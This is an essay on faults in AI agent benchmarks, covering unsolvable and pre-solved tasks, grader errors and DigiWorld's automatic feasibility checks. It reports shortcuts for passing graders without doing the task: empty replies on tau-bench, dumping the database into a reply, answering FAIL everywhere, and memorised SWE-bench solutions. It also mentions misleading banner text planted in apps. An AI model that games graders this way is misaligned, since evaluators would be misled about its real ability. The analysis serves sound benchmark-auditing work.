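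Ullrich and colleagues tested seven agents in this way on OpenApps, whose six apps include a calendar, a shop and a messenger. The agents attempted 15 simple tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list. The researchers varied the apps in eight ways. Four variations changed the apps' appearance, such as by using a dark theme or an ornate font, and four changed their content, such as by translating it into German or adding misleading text.

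Across more than 10,000 runs, success rates varied widely between versions, even though the tasks were simple. Kimi-VL, a small model that reads images and text, completed 63% of tasks on the version where it did best and 4% on the one where it did worst. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate at sending a message ranged from 20% to 75%. For three of the models, results varied more than twice as much across versions as within a single one. An evaluator who tested only one version would have thought these agents much more reliable than they were.

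Some of the variations were much harsher than an ordinary redesign. Kimi-VL's score fell most when the apps were in German or contained adversarial text, such as a banner stating that the task was already complete. The averages leave out tasks that an agent failed on every version. Each task was run only three times per version, so chance accounts for part of the differences. Still, even a dark theme clearly lowered the score of UI-TARS, which works only from screenshots. Other models did not show the same pattern, so a correction that suited one agent would not suit the rest.

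OpenApps applies one variation at a time. With 15 tasks and eight variations, a person could check all 120 combinations in a few days.

### DigiWorld's 3.2 million configurations

D'Oro and colleagues combine several kinds of variation in DigiWorld. Its 387 scenarios produce over 4,300 specific instructions, such as "Send $50 to Alice" and "Send $200 to Bob". Each app also has about ten sets of data, ten visual themes and ten starting screens. The evaluator can vary each of these separately.

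In one run, the agent might have to pay Alice starting from the home screen of a light-coloured app with three contacts. In the next, the same task might start on the settings page of a dark app with 50 contacts. The recorded tap on Alice's name would then hit something else. The replay script succeeded only on simple tasks such as logging out or opening the contact list, where the right button stays in the same place.

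Before each run, the software loads the chosen database and starting screen into a simulated Android phone and adds any records the task needs. The agent then taps, types and scrolls through the app. Afterwards, the grader checks whether the expected records in the app's database have changed. In 150 of the scenarios, the agent has to find information instead, and the grader takes the correct answer from the same database. A task such as "Find the most recent transaction" therefore has a different answer for each set of data, and nobody has to write those answers by hand.

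Some memorisation is possible despite the variation. The 15 apps and 387 scenarios stay the same, so an agent trained on them could learn where each app's menus are. It would still have to read the screen to find the right person or amount, but it would have an advantage over an agent that had never seen the apps.

DigiWorld's realism is also less certain than its rating suggests. D'Oro and colleagues give it full marks, but their scale allows only partial marks for purpose-built apps that are not clones of real products. OpenApps lost marks partly for this reason, and they describe DigiWorld's apps as purpose-built too. They may have rated DigiWorld's apps more highly because those apps appear to have more functions than the ones in OpenApps.

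There are too many combinations for any evaluator to run them all. D'Oro and colleagues say a typical evaluation uses 7,740 rollouts per model, or 20 for each scenario, and estimate that this takes a few hours on many machines at once. The rollouts cover at most 0.25% of the configurations, but a random sample is enough to estimate an average.

Checking the configurations is harder. Some combinations make no sense, such as asking an agent to send $200 from an account that holds $50 or to delete a message that isn't there. A person spending one minute on each configuration would need about 53,000 hours to check 3.2 million of them, or roughly 27 years of full-time work. Checking the 7,740 in one sample would take about 129 hours, but each new sample would need a new check. DigiWorld therefore relies on automatic integrity checks to remove faulty combinations before any agent starts.

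## Unsolvable and pre-solved tasks, and how they move a score

A program that generates millions of configurations will produce some that make no sense, and people who write tasks by hand make similar mistakes. Freezing the environment doesn't remove these faults.

Unsolvable configurations lower scores and pre-solved ones raise them. The size of the effect depends on how many of each the benchmark contains and on the agent, because the same faults can lower a strong agent's score and raise a weak one's.

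### How faults arise in a frozen environment

Sometimes the environment lacks the data a task needs. Evaluators run WebArena's websites themselves and have to download the data first. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on only 789 of the 812 tasks in a corrected version of WebArena because the team could not download the Wikipedia data for the other 23. Running those tasks without the data could have lowered an agent's score by up to 2.8 percentage points.

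One missing record can have the same effect on a single task. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop by looking up and changing records in a database. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) includes a rubric for distinguishing agents' mistakes on this benchmark from faults in the benchmark. One such fault is an expected action that conflicts with what the database returned during the run. For instance, the answer key might require the agent to cancel a booking that no search finds.

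Setup steps can also run too early. On the cloud machines that XLANG Lab used for OSWorld, LibreOffice could take a minute to open the first time, so a script that pressed keys after a few seconds would have pressed them before the window existed. XLANG Lab changed its setup code to wait until a file had opened before continuing, and adjusted the pauses for different types of machine. It also installed fonts whose absence had altered the layout of some documents and slides.

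The same task files can therefore work on one machine and fail on another. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the reference solutions for 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0 on their own machines. Twenty-two solutions failed the benchmark's tests, ten produced no verdict and one environment did not build. The team attributes all 33 cases to its own set-up and left those tasks out. An evaluator who had not run the reference solutions might have counted these tasks as failures by the agent.

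Wrong reference answers are easier to recognise when someone checks them. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task from τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, in which a customer cancels two reservations and asks for the total cost of the other upcoming flights. Those flights cost $402 and $306. The agent made every expected change to the database and correctly answered $708, but the grader failed the agent because its reply did not contain "1628".

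In other tasks, the reference answer is right but the grader accepts too few alternatives. One OSWorld instruction is to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. An empty line separates them, and XLANG Lab decided that the agent may either change that line's spacing or leave it alone. A grader that compares the result with a single reference document fails one of these two acceptable results. Epoch AI also found several instructions that don't specify an action. In one, a user complains that Chrome always opens funbrain.com and asks what to do. An agent that takes the question literally replies with advice and leaves the settings unchanged.

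A goal can also be met before the agent starts. XLANG Lab's example is a request to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where Bluetooth is already unavailable. If the grader checks only that Bluetooth is off, an agent that does nothing passes. If the grader expects the agent to call the task infeasible, an agent that reports success fails. Programs that combine instructions with random starting states can easily create such cases, for example by asking for dark mode in an app that already uses a dark theme.

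A lax grader is a related problem, although the agent must still do something to pass. Another OSWorld task starts with a spreadsheet zoomed to 260% and asks the agent to zoom out a little. According to Epoch AI, the grader accepts any lower value, including an unreadable 10%.

### Tasks that are impossible on purpose

About 8% of OSWorld tasks are deliberately infeasible, usually because the application lacks the requested function. These are valid tests because a person at the same computer would also have to say that the request can't be met, and the grader gives credit for that answer. When a task is impossible by accident, the grader checks for a finished result, so an agent that correctly reports the problem gets no credit.

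An agent can score points on deliberately infeasible tasks by giving up. One that answered FAIL to every OSWorld task without looking at the screen would score about 8%. A cautious agent may therefore score a few points higher than a persistent one without being better at using a computer.

Designers can also be wrong about a task being impossible. XLANG Lab had marked one task infeasible because the code editor VS Code had no suitable built-in option for changing its background, but some agents installed an extension to change it. In other tasks, agents combined several applications when the designers had considered only one. These agents did what the user asked, but the grader accepted only FAIL, so an agent that gave up because it didn't know of a solution would have passed instead.

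A few words in the instruction can change which answer is right. XLANG Lab notes that downloading an image is feasible, but downloading one in GIMP, an image editor, is not. Some instructions had left out the program's name.

Written rules cause similar trouble in customer service tasks. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies seven airline tasks from the τ-bench family in which an ambiguous policy leaves no single correct outcome. The maintainers of τ³-bench, a later release, revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven. Two of them depend on the same policy clause, but in the revised version the agent should allow a workaround in one and refuse it in the other. The maintainers changed what the simulated customers say but not the clause, so anyone who writes a new task about it will face the same ambiguity.

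### A do-nothing agent on τ-bench

A task can be both deliberately infeasible and pre-solved. In τ-bench, some customers ask for things the airline forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket, recognise the rule and refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so the grader checks that the final database matches the original.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returns only empty responses and so leaves the database unchanged. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

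The GPT-4o agent must have failed some of the tasks that the empty agent passed, because otherwise it would have scored at least 38%. It most likely failed them by making changes that it should have refused. The impossible tasks therefore still distinguish an agent that follows the airline's rules from one that breaks them, although an agent that does nothing passes them just as well as one that considers the request and refuses it.

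Zhu and colleagues found another shortcut in the same benchmark. In 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the grader checks whether the agent's reply contains a piece of text from the database, so an agent can pass the check by printing the entire database. An agent that uses both shortcuts scores 40% on the airline tasks.

Some of these problems remained in later versions. Zhang and colleagues examined 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench. In 24 tasks, all from the airline set, the reference solution makes no change to the database. An empty run received full marks in 23 of those, or 16% of all the tasks examined. In another 33 tasks, the grader rejected an empty run but accepted at least one run that was slightly wrong, such as one with a missing step. The grader caught only about half of these slightly wrong runs.

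By contrast, an agent that did nothing failed every task the team could test from Terminal-Bench (33 tasks) and TB-Science, a related science benchmark (39 tasks). These tasks ask the agent to produce or change files, so doing nothing rarely passes. The share of pre-solved tasks evidently varies widely between benchmarks, so a figure from one can't be applied to another.

OSWorld at least requires the agent to state a conclusion, by answering FAIL. The original WebArena expects the answer "N/A" on unachievable tasks, but Zhu and colleagues found that its AI judge also accepted an empty reply. The software company ServiceNow maintains a corrected version of WebArena, described in *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*. There the agent has to choose a specific status, such as "not found" or "permission denied", so an agent that guesses must still guess the right reason.

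### A formula for the observed score

One equation can describe how both kinds of fault affect a score. Let u be the share of tasks that are unsolvable and w the share that are pre-solved. The remaining tasks, a share of 1 − u − w, are valid, including deliberately infeasible tasks that the grader handles correctly.

Let s be the agent's success rate on the valid tasks, which is what the evaluator wants to know. Let a be the average credit it earns on pre-solved tasks and b the average credit it earns on unsolvable ones. Multiplying each share by the credit earned on it and adding the results gives the observed score:

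S = (1 − u − w)s + wa + ub

An agent that leaves every pre-solved task alone has a = 1. For tasks that are strictly unsolvable, b = 0. But agents pass some tasks that reviewers had judged impossible, so b is worth keeping in the formula.

If 8% of tasks are unsolvable and 5% are pre-solved, with a = 1 and b = 0, the formula becomes S = 0.87s + 0.05.

| Success rate on valid tasks | Observed score | Error |
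|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.4% | +2.4 points |
| 38.5% | 38.5% | 0 |
| 60% | 57.2% | −2.8 points |
| 90% | 83.3% | −6.7 points |
| 100% | 92.0% | −8.0 points |

An agent earns 5 of a possible 13 points on the faulty tasks, or about 38.5%. These tasks therefore raise the overall score of an agent that earns less than 38.5% on the valid tasks and lower the score of one that earns more.

The faulty tasks also narrow the gaps between agents' scores. If two agents earn the same credit on the faulty tasks, a 10-point gap on the valid tasks becomes an 8.7-point gap in the overall results. Their ranking stays the same, but the smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance.

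### When the better agent ranks lower

Agents can score differently on the same faulty task. Suppose a task says "Turn on notifications" and they are already on. One agent leaves the switch alone and passes. Another assumes the instruction calls for an action, taps the switch, turns notifications off and fails.

Suppose the first agent succeeds on 60% of valid tasks and passes every pre-solved one, for an observed score of 57.2%. The second agent succeeds on 63% of valid tasks but disturbs most of the pre-solved states and passes only 40% of those tasks (a = 0.4). Its score is 0.87 × 63% + 0.05 × 40%, or 56.8%. The second agent ranks lower even though it does better on the valid tasks, which are the only ones that test anything. To overtake the first agent, it would need a success rate above 63.4% on valid tasks.

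The second agent arguably deserves to lose points, since a careful assistant would check the setting before changing it. A benchmark could test this fairly with tasks designed for the purpose. Here, though, the number of such tasks is an accident of the setup, and readers of the score don't know that it measures this kind of care.

A change in the number of faulty tasks can also hide progress. Suppose a benchmark has no pre-solved tasks, but 5% of its tasks are unsolvable. An agent that passes 60% of the valid tasks scores 57%. A year later, 15% of the tasks are unsolvable, and a new agent passes 67% of the valid tasks. It also scores 57%, to the nearest point, so the scores don't show the seven-point gain on valid tasks.

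*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) shows how much faulty tasks can affect real results. The paper compares four ways of prompting GPT-4o on τ-bench's airline tasks, then recalculates the scores without the tasks that had errors in the answer key.

| Method | All tasks | Without faulty answer keys |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct (alternates reasoning and actions) | 39.6% | 49.4% |
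| Function calling | 42.4% | 55.3% |
| Self-reflection | 44.8% | 51.7% |
| IRMA (the paper's own method) | 45.2% | 57.1% |

Every score rose by 7 to 13 points, and function calling moved ahead of self-reflection. The change in order is less certain, because the paper may not have removed the same tasks for all four methods. The percentages match whole numbers of runs on 34 tasks for three of the methods, but on 36 tasks for self-reflection.

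For the other three methods, the figures imply that the agents passed 15% to 20% of their attempts on the 16 removed tasks. They may have passed tasks with faulty answer keys by sometimes making the same mistake as the person who wrote the key.

### WebArena's 812 tasks

WebArena is a good test of how many faults remain when websites can't change. *WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) audited every instruction, reference answer and grader across all 812 tasks and found ambiguous instructions and graders that did not match the task.

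Some of the original graders were too strict. One task requires the "full address" of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls. Agents formatted their answers in different ways, which made them hard for the grader to compare. ServiceNow's *Data Schema Changes* describes a new instruction that requires the name, state and postcode of each airport in separate fields. The team also made the comparison more flexible, so "Jan" and "January" now count as the same month.

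Other graders were too lenient. If a task called for a piece of information, the original grader sometimes checked only whether the agent had reached the right page. An agent could therefore pass without reporting the information, even if it had run out of steps. The new version makes the agent state what kind of task it carried out and whether it succeeded.

A third group of tasks had no answer that a program could check, so the team reworded them, as ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* explains. A request for the main criticisms of a product became a request for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. The new task is easier to grade, but the agent no longer has to decide which complaints matter, so results on the two versions are not comparable even if both are graded correctly.

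El hattami and colleagues tested one baseline agent, and the corrected version produced about 11% fewer false negatives (successful runs that the grader rejects). The abstract doesn't give the number of runs behind this figure, so it can't be converted into a change in the agent's score. ServiceNow's overview describes the types of fault but doesn't count them, so u and w for the original WebArena are unknown.

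The paper's abstract describes a "Hard" subset of 137 tasks, but ServiceNow's *Hard Subset* lists 258. Anyone comparing two "WebArena Verified Hard" scores should first check that both cover the same tasks.

A smaller study, *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026), does report changed scores. It tested GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks with the original graders. The agent had an added memory and, in some runs, a written guide to the steps. People then reviewed every run the graders had marked as failed and accepted those where the evidence clearly showed that the agent had met the request.

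| Set-up | Step limit | Passed by the grader | Passed after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 15 | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) |
| Memory | 25 | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) |
| Memory and guide | 15 | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) |
| Memory and guide | 25 | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) |

The review added 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points to the scores. In the grader's results, the agent without a guide completed six fewer tasks when given ten more steps. After the review, the difference was one task. Most of the drop came from correct work that the grader did not count, so someone who relied on the grader might have concluded that extra steps made the agent worse.

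The corrected scores are probably somewhat too high, because nobody reviewed the runs the grader passed. Zhu and colleagues also found wrongly passed runs, and estimate that WebArena's graders overstate agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. The two estimates come from different agents and task sets, so subtracting one from the other would not give a reliable net error.

Many of these faults also affect only some agents. A strict grader may reject one correct answer and accept another that happens to use the expected format. For such a task, b is the share of correct solutions that the grader accepts, and it can differ between two equally capable agents.

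### SWE-bench Verified's tests

SWE-bench grades agents with software tests, which give it a reputation for objectivity but sometimes reject fixes that work. Each task comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent sees the report and the code but not the tests, and passes if its changes satisfy all of them. The tests were part of the original programmer's fix, so they sometimes check for that particular fix.

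OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults survived this review. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers checking each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

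- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the code that the agent had no reason to choose. One task from the project pylint fails unless the agent creates a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't mention. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but the tests cover two more that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.
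- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If those tasks were unsolvable and every other task were sound, a perfect agent would score 83.6%. The best published result at the time was 80.9%, which would mean the agent had solved almost 97% of the valid tasks.

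However, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the audit had judged almost impossible. Those successes add 6.2 points to its score on the full benchmark. OpenAI suspects that the model had seen the solutions in its training data. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it had information about the parameter from a later release of Django.

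In the formula, b was well above zero, and it measured memory. If two models are equally good at the valid tasks, but one remembers the solutions to 31 of the faulty tasks and the other remembers none, the first will score 6.2 points higher. Faulty tasks can therefore distort the ranking even when they seem to cap every score at the same level.

An audit of failures also misses tests that are too lenient, because models pass them. Zhang and colleagues cite an outside check that found tests accepting wrong solutions in 26 of the 500 tasks, or 5.2%. Like pre-solved tasks, these raise scores, although the agent still has to submit something plausible.

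OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. Researchers then investigated them with AI agents and judged 200 broken, while a separate review by five engineers per task put the number at 249.

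Agents can still pass some of these broken tasks. If they earned no credit on the broken 30% of tasks, the highest possible score would be 70%, but the best model had already reached 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of them. Some had tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. If an audit reports only one total for faulty tasks, readers can't tell whether the faults make the score too high or too low.

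### OSWorld-Verified near 90%

The same difficulty affects the top of the OSWorld-Verified table. In August 2026, the best entry in Yutori's copy of the table scored 90.2%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0%. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of tasks have serious errors, which include both graders that are too strict and graders that are too lax. The table below applies the formula to both scores under different assumptions.

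| Assumption about faulty tasks | Best entry on valid tasks | Claude Fable 5 on valid tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% are faulty, and agents fail all of them | Over 100% | 95.6% |
| 10% are faulty, and agents pass half of them | 94.7% | 90.0% |
| 10% are faulty, and agents pass all of them | 89.1% | 84.4% |
| Maintainers have repaired all of them | 90.2% | 86.0% |

The first assumption can't be right, because it implies a ceiling of 90% and the best entry scores slightly higher. Either some of the faulty tasks can be passed, or there are fewer of them than Epoch AI estimated. The estimate predates some repairs, so the share of faulty tasks may well be lower now.

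If both systems earn the same credit on the faulty tasks, the 4.2-point gap between them would be 4.7 points on valid tasks in each of the last two cases with faults.

The formula also helps check published estimates of the damage. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks (28%) in the original OSWorld. They report that this lowered the score of ByteDance's UI-TARS model on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. But a broken task lowers an agent's score only if the agent would have passed it when it worked. The loss equals the share of broken tasks multiplied by the agent's success rate on working ones, so it reaches 28 points only if UI-TARS would have passed all 13. An agent that passes half of the working tasks would lose about 14 points.

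### Generated configurations

None of these audits measures u and w across configurations that a program generates from templates and random data. WebArena comes closest, with 812 tasks from 241 templates, but its published audit figures don't separate the two kinds of fault. The benchmark ratings by D'Oro and colleagues don't count faulty configurations either.

Fault rates from hand-written benchmarks are a poor guide to those in generated ones. A person who writes one task at a time usually looks at the starting state, while a program may pair an instruction with data that nobody has checked against it. Faults in generated tasks also come in groups. DigiWorld has about 8,000 configurations for each of its 387 scenarios, so an error in one scenario's grader could affect thousands of them. If an evaluator runs every scenario equally often, an error that makes all of one scenario's configurations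 unsolvable would affect only about 0.26% of the runs. Ten such errors could lower a score by up to 2.6 points, and testing more configurations of the same scenarios would not reduce the loss.

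## Checking task configurations against stored data before any run

Some faults in a generated task are visible in the app's starting data. If the instruction is to pay Bob and the user has no contact called Bob, a program can detect this with one database query, without starting an agent or opening the app. D'Oro and colleagues use such queries to decide which of DigiWorld's combinations to keep.

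### DigiWorld's three checks

Each DigiWorld app comes with about ten profiles, each a database of one user's contacts, messages, payments and other records. For each scenario, the designers write a grader, several concrete instructions and any extra records the task needs, such as an email the agent has to answer. Three automatic checks then determine which instructions fit which profiles.

| Check | Input | Output |
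|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Extra records with placeholders, and one profile's database | The same records with values from that profile |
| Feasibility | One instruction, its constraints and one profile | Compatible or not |
| Triviality | The grader and the starting state of a compatible profile | Keep the profile, or drop it if the grader already passes |

The coherence check replaces each placeholder with a value from the profile. "current_user_email" becomes the user's address. In the smart-home app, "first_room_id" becomes the number of a room in the profile. "middle_transaction_time" gives a new payment a date in the middle of the existing payments, so the new one doesn't always appear at the top of the list. In the payment app, "safe_amount" becomes a sum below the user's balance. The grader also receives details from the profile, such as the user's PIN, so that it judges the agent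 by the right values.

The feasibility check tests four kinds of constraint:

- A record exists. For example, the user must have at least one account.
- Enough records exist. A task might need at least two completed transactions.
- A balance suffices. The wallet must cover the transfer, so the threshold depends on the amount in the instruction.
- A limit is not reached. A task that adds an address might require the user to have fewer than three saved addresses.

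The designers write some constraints on the profiles, and the software derives more from the placeholders. For example, if an extra record mentions "first_room_id", the software requires the profile to contain a room. The result is a list of compatible profiles for each instruction.

The triviality filter runs the grader on the starting state of every profile on that list and drops any profile whose starting state already passes, for instance because the right payment is already in the database. This serves the same purpose as testing with an agent that does nothing, but needs no run. The remaining pairs of instruction and profile can appear with different themes and starting screens.

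With over 4,300 instructions and about ten profiles each, there are roughly 43,000 pairs to check. If each check takes a tenth of a second, one computer would finish in about 70 minutes.

### An example with ten profiles

The numbers in this example are invented. The instruction is "Send $200 to Bob", and the grader passes the agent if the database contains a $200 payment to Bob.

| Profile | Bob is a contact | Balance is at least $200 | $200 payment to Bob already exists | Result |
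|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Yes | Yes | No | Keep |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Drop: pre-solved |
| 7 | No | Yes | No | Drop: no Bob |
| 8 | No | No | No | Drop: no Bob, too little money |
| 9 and 10 | Yes | No | No | Drop: too little money |

Suppose an evaluator skips the checks and runs each agent once on every profile. An agent that completes every task that can be completed passes on profiles 1 to 6 and scores 60%. An agent that does nothing passes on profile 6 and scores 10%. With the checks, only profiles 1 to 5 remain, and the two agents score 100% and 0%. The unchecked set has u = 40% and w = 10% in the score formula, so all real differences between agents shrink by half.

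Two profiles lack Bob, three have too little money and one is pre-solved. That makes six faults in five profiles, because profile 8 lacks both Bob and enough money. Adding Bob to every contact list would make profile 7 usable but not profile 8, and a program that stopped at the first fault in each profile would not have warned the designers about profile 8's balance.

More profiles could stay if the instruction used placeholders instead of Bob and $200. Each profile with a contact and some money would supply an existing contact and an amount its balance covers. The agent would then send different sums to different people, so the profiles would no longer test exactly the same request.

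### What the grader counts as success

Profile 6 is pre-solved only because the grader checks whether a payment exists. If it checked for a new payment, the old one would not count, and the agent would have to send another $200. An agent that did nothing would then fail, so the designers could keep the profile.

A grader that requires a change from the starting state can make a settings task unsolvable. Suppose the instruction is "Turn on dark mode" and dark mode is already on. A grader that checks only the final setting passes an agent that does nothing. A grader that requires a change fails that agent, but it also fails one that switches dark mode off and on again, because the final state is the same as the first. A triviality filter that runs this grader on the starting state would not detect the fault, because the grader fails there, as it would on a sound task.

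This matters for DigiWorld because D'Oro and colleagues describe its graders as comparing the final state with the initial one. If every grader required a difference, the triviality filter would never drop anything, because it would be comparing the starting state with itself. But they report that the filter drops profiles in which the right record exists by coincidence, so at least some graders must be able to judge a single state, though they don't explain which ones.

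A checker can avoid the problem by testing the goal separately from the grader. It first checks whether the goal is already true, then whether the instruction requires a new event, such as a payment, or only a certain condition, such as a dark screen. *VeriCUA* (2026) includes a prompt for writing success requirements on Android that allows for both. The prompt gives "brightness setting equals maximum" as an example of a final condition, but also calls for some facts to be stated relative to the start of the run, "not mere existence".

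Another solution is to clear the old data. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) describes a task in which the agent sends a text message. The setup code first empties the phone's message database, so any matching message must come from the agent, and the checker only has to test whether one exists. For questions such as "What events do I have October 15 2023?", the software adds other random events to the calendar but none on that date, so they can't change the answer. Clearing data makes the test less realistic, because few people have a phone with no messages.

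A task can also be partly solved at the start. AndroidWorld's grader for "Turn on WiFi and open [app]" gives half the credit for each part. If WiFi were already on, an agent that did nothing would score 0.5, and a filter that removed only tasks with a full starting score would keep the task. The checker should therefore record the grader's score on the starting state, even when it is below the pass mark.

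### Constraints that miss a fault or invent one

A constraint covers only what its writer thought of. Bob may be in the contact list and the wallet may hold $500, but if the app limits new users to $100 a day, the $200 payment still fails. Deriving constraints from placeholders doesn't help, because no placeholder corresponds to the daily limit.

*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) presents a method for generating customer-service tasks that checks more conditions than DigiWorld's four constraint types. The language model that writes a new database must check that totals add up and that every record has the status an action requires. Some tasks have two databases, one for the company and one for the customer's device, and these must agree. The model must also check that any repair the customer has to carry out actually changes something. A reviewer, given a separate prompt, looks for defects that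 make a task impossible. However, a model that makes a mistake in the data may also miss it in its own review.

People still find faults after careful automatic checks. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) presents 580 customer-service tasks with emotional simulated customers. Its developers require each task to have a reference solution that works when a program replays it, which is a stricter test than a database query. They also had people review every task, and the reviewers found 101 (17%) that needed correction. Some of these tasks may have been solvable, but the figure is a reason to doubt that a benchmark is free of faults because it passes a data check.

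Constraints can also be too strict. In the example, profiles 9 and 10 fail because the wallet holds less than $200. If the app lets users top up the wallet from a bank account, the agent could still make the payment, so the checker would have rejected a solvable task. *HERA* (2026) describes a benchmark of paired tasks with the same goal, one feasible and one not. Reviewers of the infeasible version identify what blocks it, then check whether another permitted approach could satisfy the request. The same review would help with any constraint that rejects many profiles.

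### When the data allow a task but the app does not

A query of stored data can show that a database contains everything a task needs, but not whether the app lets the agent complete it. Rawles and colleagues found tasks that couldn't be completed when they moved MiniWoB++, a set of small practice web pages, to a phone. They tried the tasks by hand, kept 92 and left out 11. In some of the omitted tasks, dragging an object scrolled the page and moved the task out of view. In others, sliders didn't work or the page displayed only some of its columns.

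Some interface faults appear only with certain data. While testing *SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that monitor websites over long periods, its developers found that a research-paper app did not display correctly when a search returned no results. A profile with no matching papers would therefore break the page, even though an empty result is valid in the database.

Forms add their own rules. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of office tasks on the business software ServiceNow. In one form, marking a problem as "Resolved" makes the resolution notes field compulsory. If an instruction gives the new status but no notes, a program that checks only whether the record exists may classify it as feasible.

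Whether a task can be done may also depend on the device. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) had to divide AndroidWorld's tasks among real phones, cloud machines and the standard AndroidWorld emulator. Some tasks needed real phones because they required Bluetooth or a clock that could be reset. Others, such as those involving text messages or the camera, ran on the emulator because they did not work on the cloud machines.

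Describing an app's pages in a form that a program can read can help find interface problems earlier. *PhoneWorld* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks by combining descriptions of the app's content, the controls and links on each page, and the records that an action can change. Each task may only involve items that exist, operations that the pages support and outcomes that the grader can observe. This would rule out a request to delete all notes at once in an app that has no button for it, if deleting them one by one is not an option. The descriptions can still differ from the finished app, so Liu and colleagues also compile the apps, test common operations and have people look for remaining defects.

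### Themes and starting screens

DigiWorld's feasibility check covers pairs of instruction and profile. Each approved pair then produces about 100 configurations, one for every combination of theme and starting screen, but D'Oro and colleagues do not mention themes or starting screens among the check's inputs.

Themes change colours, fonts and layout density. If one theme's text is so large that the "Confirm" button falls below the bottom of a screen that doesn't scroll, about a tenth of the configurations that need the button become unsolvable, even though their data are sound.

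A task can already be complete on the starting screen. DigiWorld includes a task to show the contact list, and some apps can start on their Contacts screen. If the same app has both, an agent may pass by doing nothing. D'Oro and colleagues say their triviality filter drops profiles, so it isn't clear whether it also tests each starting screen.

Fifteen apps with ten themes and ten starting screens have about 1,500 opening views for any one choice of data. If each view takes five seconds to load, a program could run a partial test by capturing them all in about two hours and looking for missing or overlapping buttons. It would miss faults on pages that the agent reaches later.

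### Tasks made from several steps

D'Oro and colleagues built 83 of DigiWorld's 387 scenarios from several steps. Checking each step separately can miss conflicts between them. A user with $200 can send $150 to Alice or $100 to Bob, but not both. An agent also can't forward a message from a conversation it has already deleted. The checker therefore has to update the expected data after each step and test the next step against the result. The published account of the constraints doesn't explain how they apply to combined scenarios.

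*AgentSynth* (2025) describes a system that builds long computer tasks by chaining short ones, and it gives some indication of how often combined tasks go wrong. Human reviewers judged 91% of a random sample of 100 tasks feasible and realistic. In 90%, each step followed sensibly from the previous ones. The 91% figure covers both feasibility and realism, so some of the other nine tasks may have been feasible but unrealistic.

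### When the grader is wrong

The triviality filter relies on the grader, so it can't detect most of the grader's mistakes. If the grader checks the wrong table for payments, every starting state fails, and the filter keeps every profile even though the task can't be solved on any of them.

Developers can test a grader without running an agent. *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 to invent several final states for each of its phone tasks. One state is completely correct, and the others lack a required step, contain an extra change or have a wrong value. Each state is loaded directly onto the phone, and the grader is kept only if it gives every state the expected score. Otherwise, someone corrects the task by hand.

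This would expose the wrong table, because the correct final state would fail. It doesn't show that an agent could reach that state through the app. It also depends on the designers thinking of the right mistakes. In an example from the *OSWorld 2.0* paper, the task is to find the shortest walking route, but the grader checks only the places along it, so a driving route passes. Invented final states would reveal this only if one contained a driving route.

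### Do the results support DigiWorld's guarantee?

D'Oro and colleagues call all 3.2 million configurations "verified". If every configuration is solvable, a strong enough agent should complete nearly all of them, but the agents they tested are too weak to check this. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best reported score, 45.7%, and that score alone does not rule out that more than half of the configurations are unsolvable.

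The results for individual configurations don't show which ones are faulty either. Across evaluations of three leading models, about 68% of the roughly 19,500 configurations had no successes in three attempts. Some of these may be faulty, but an agent with a 30% chance of success fails three times in a row about a third of the time. HERA's reviewers likewise do not treat a model's failure as proof that a task is infeasible. Listing the configurations that all three models failed and having people try a sample would be more informative.

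### What filtering leaves out

Removing faulty configurations also changes which users and situations the benchmark represents. In the ten-profile example, this removes every user with less than $200.

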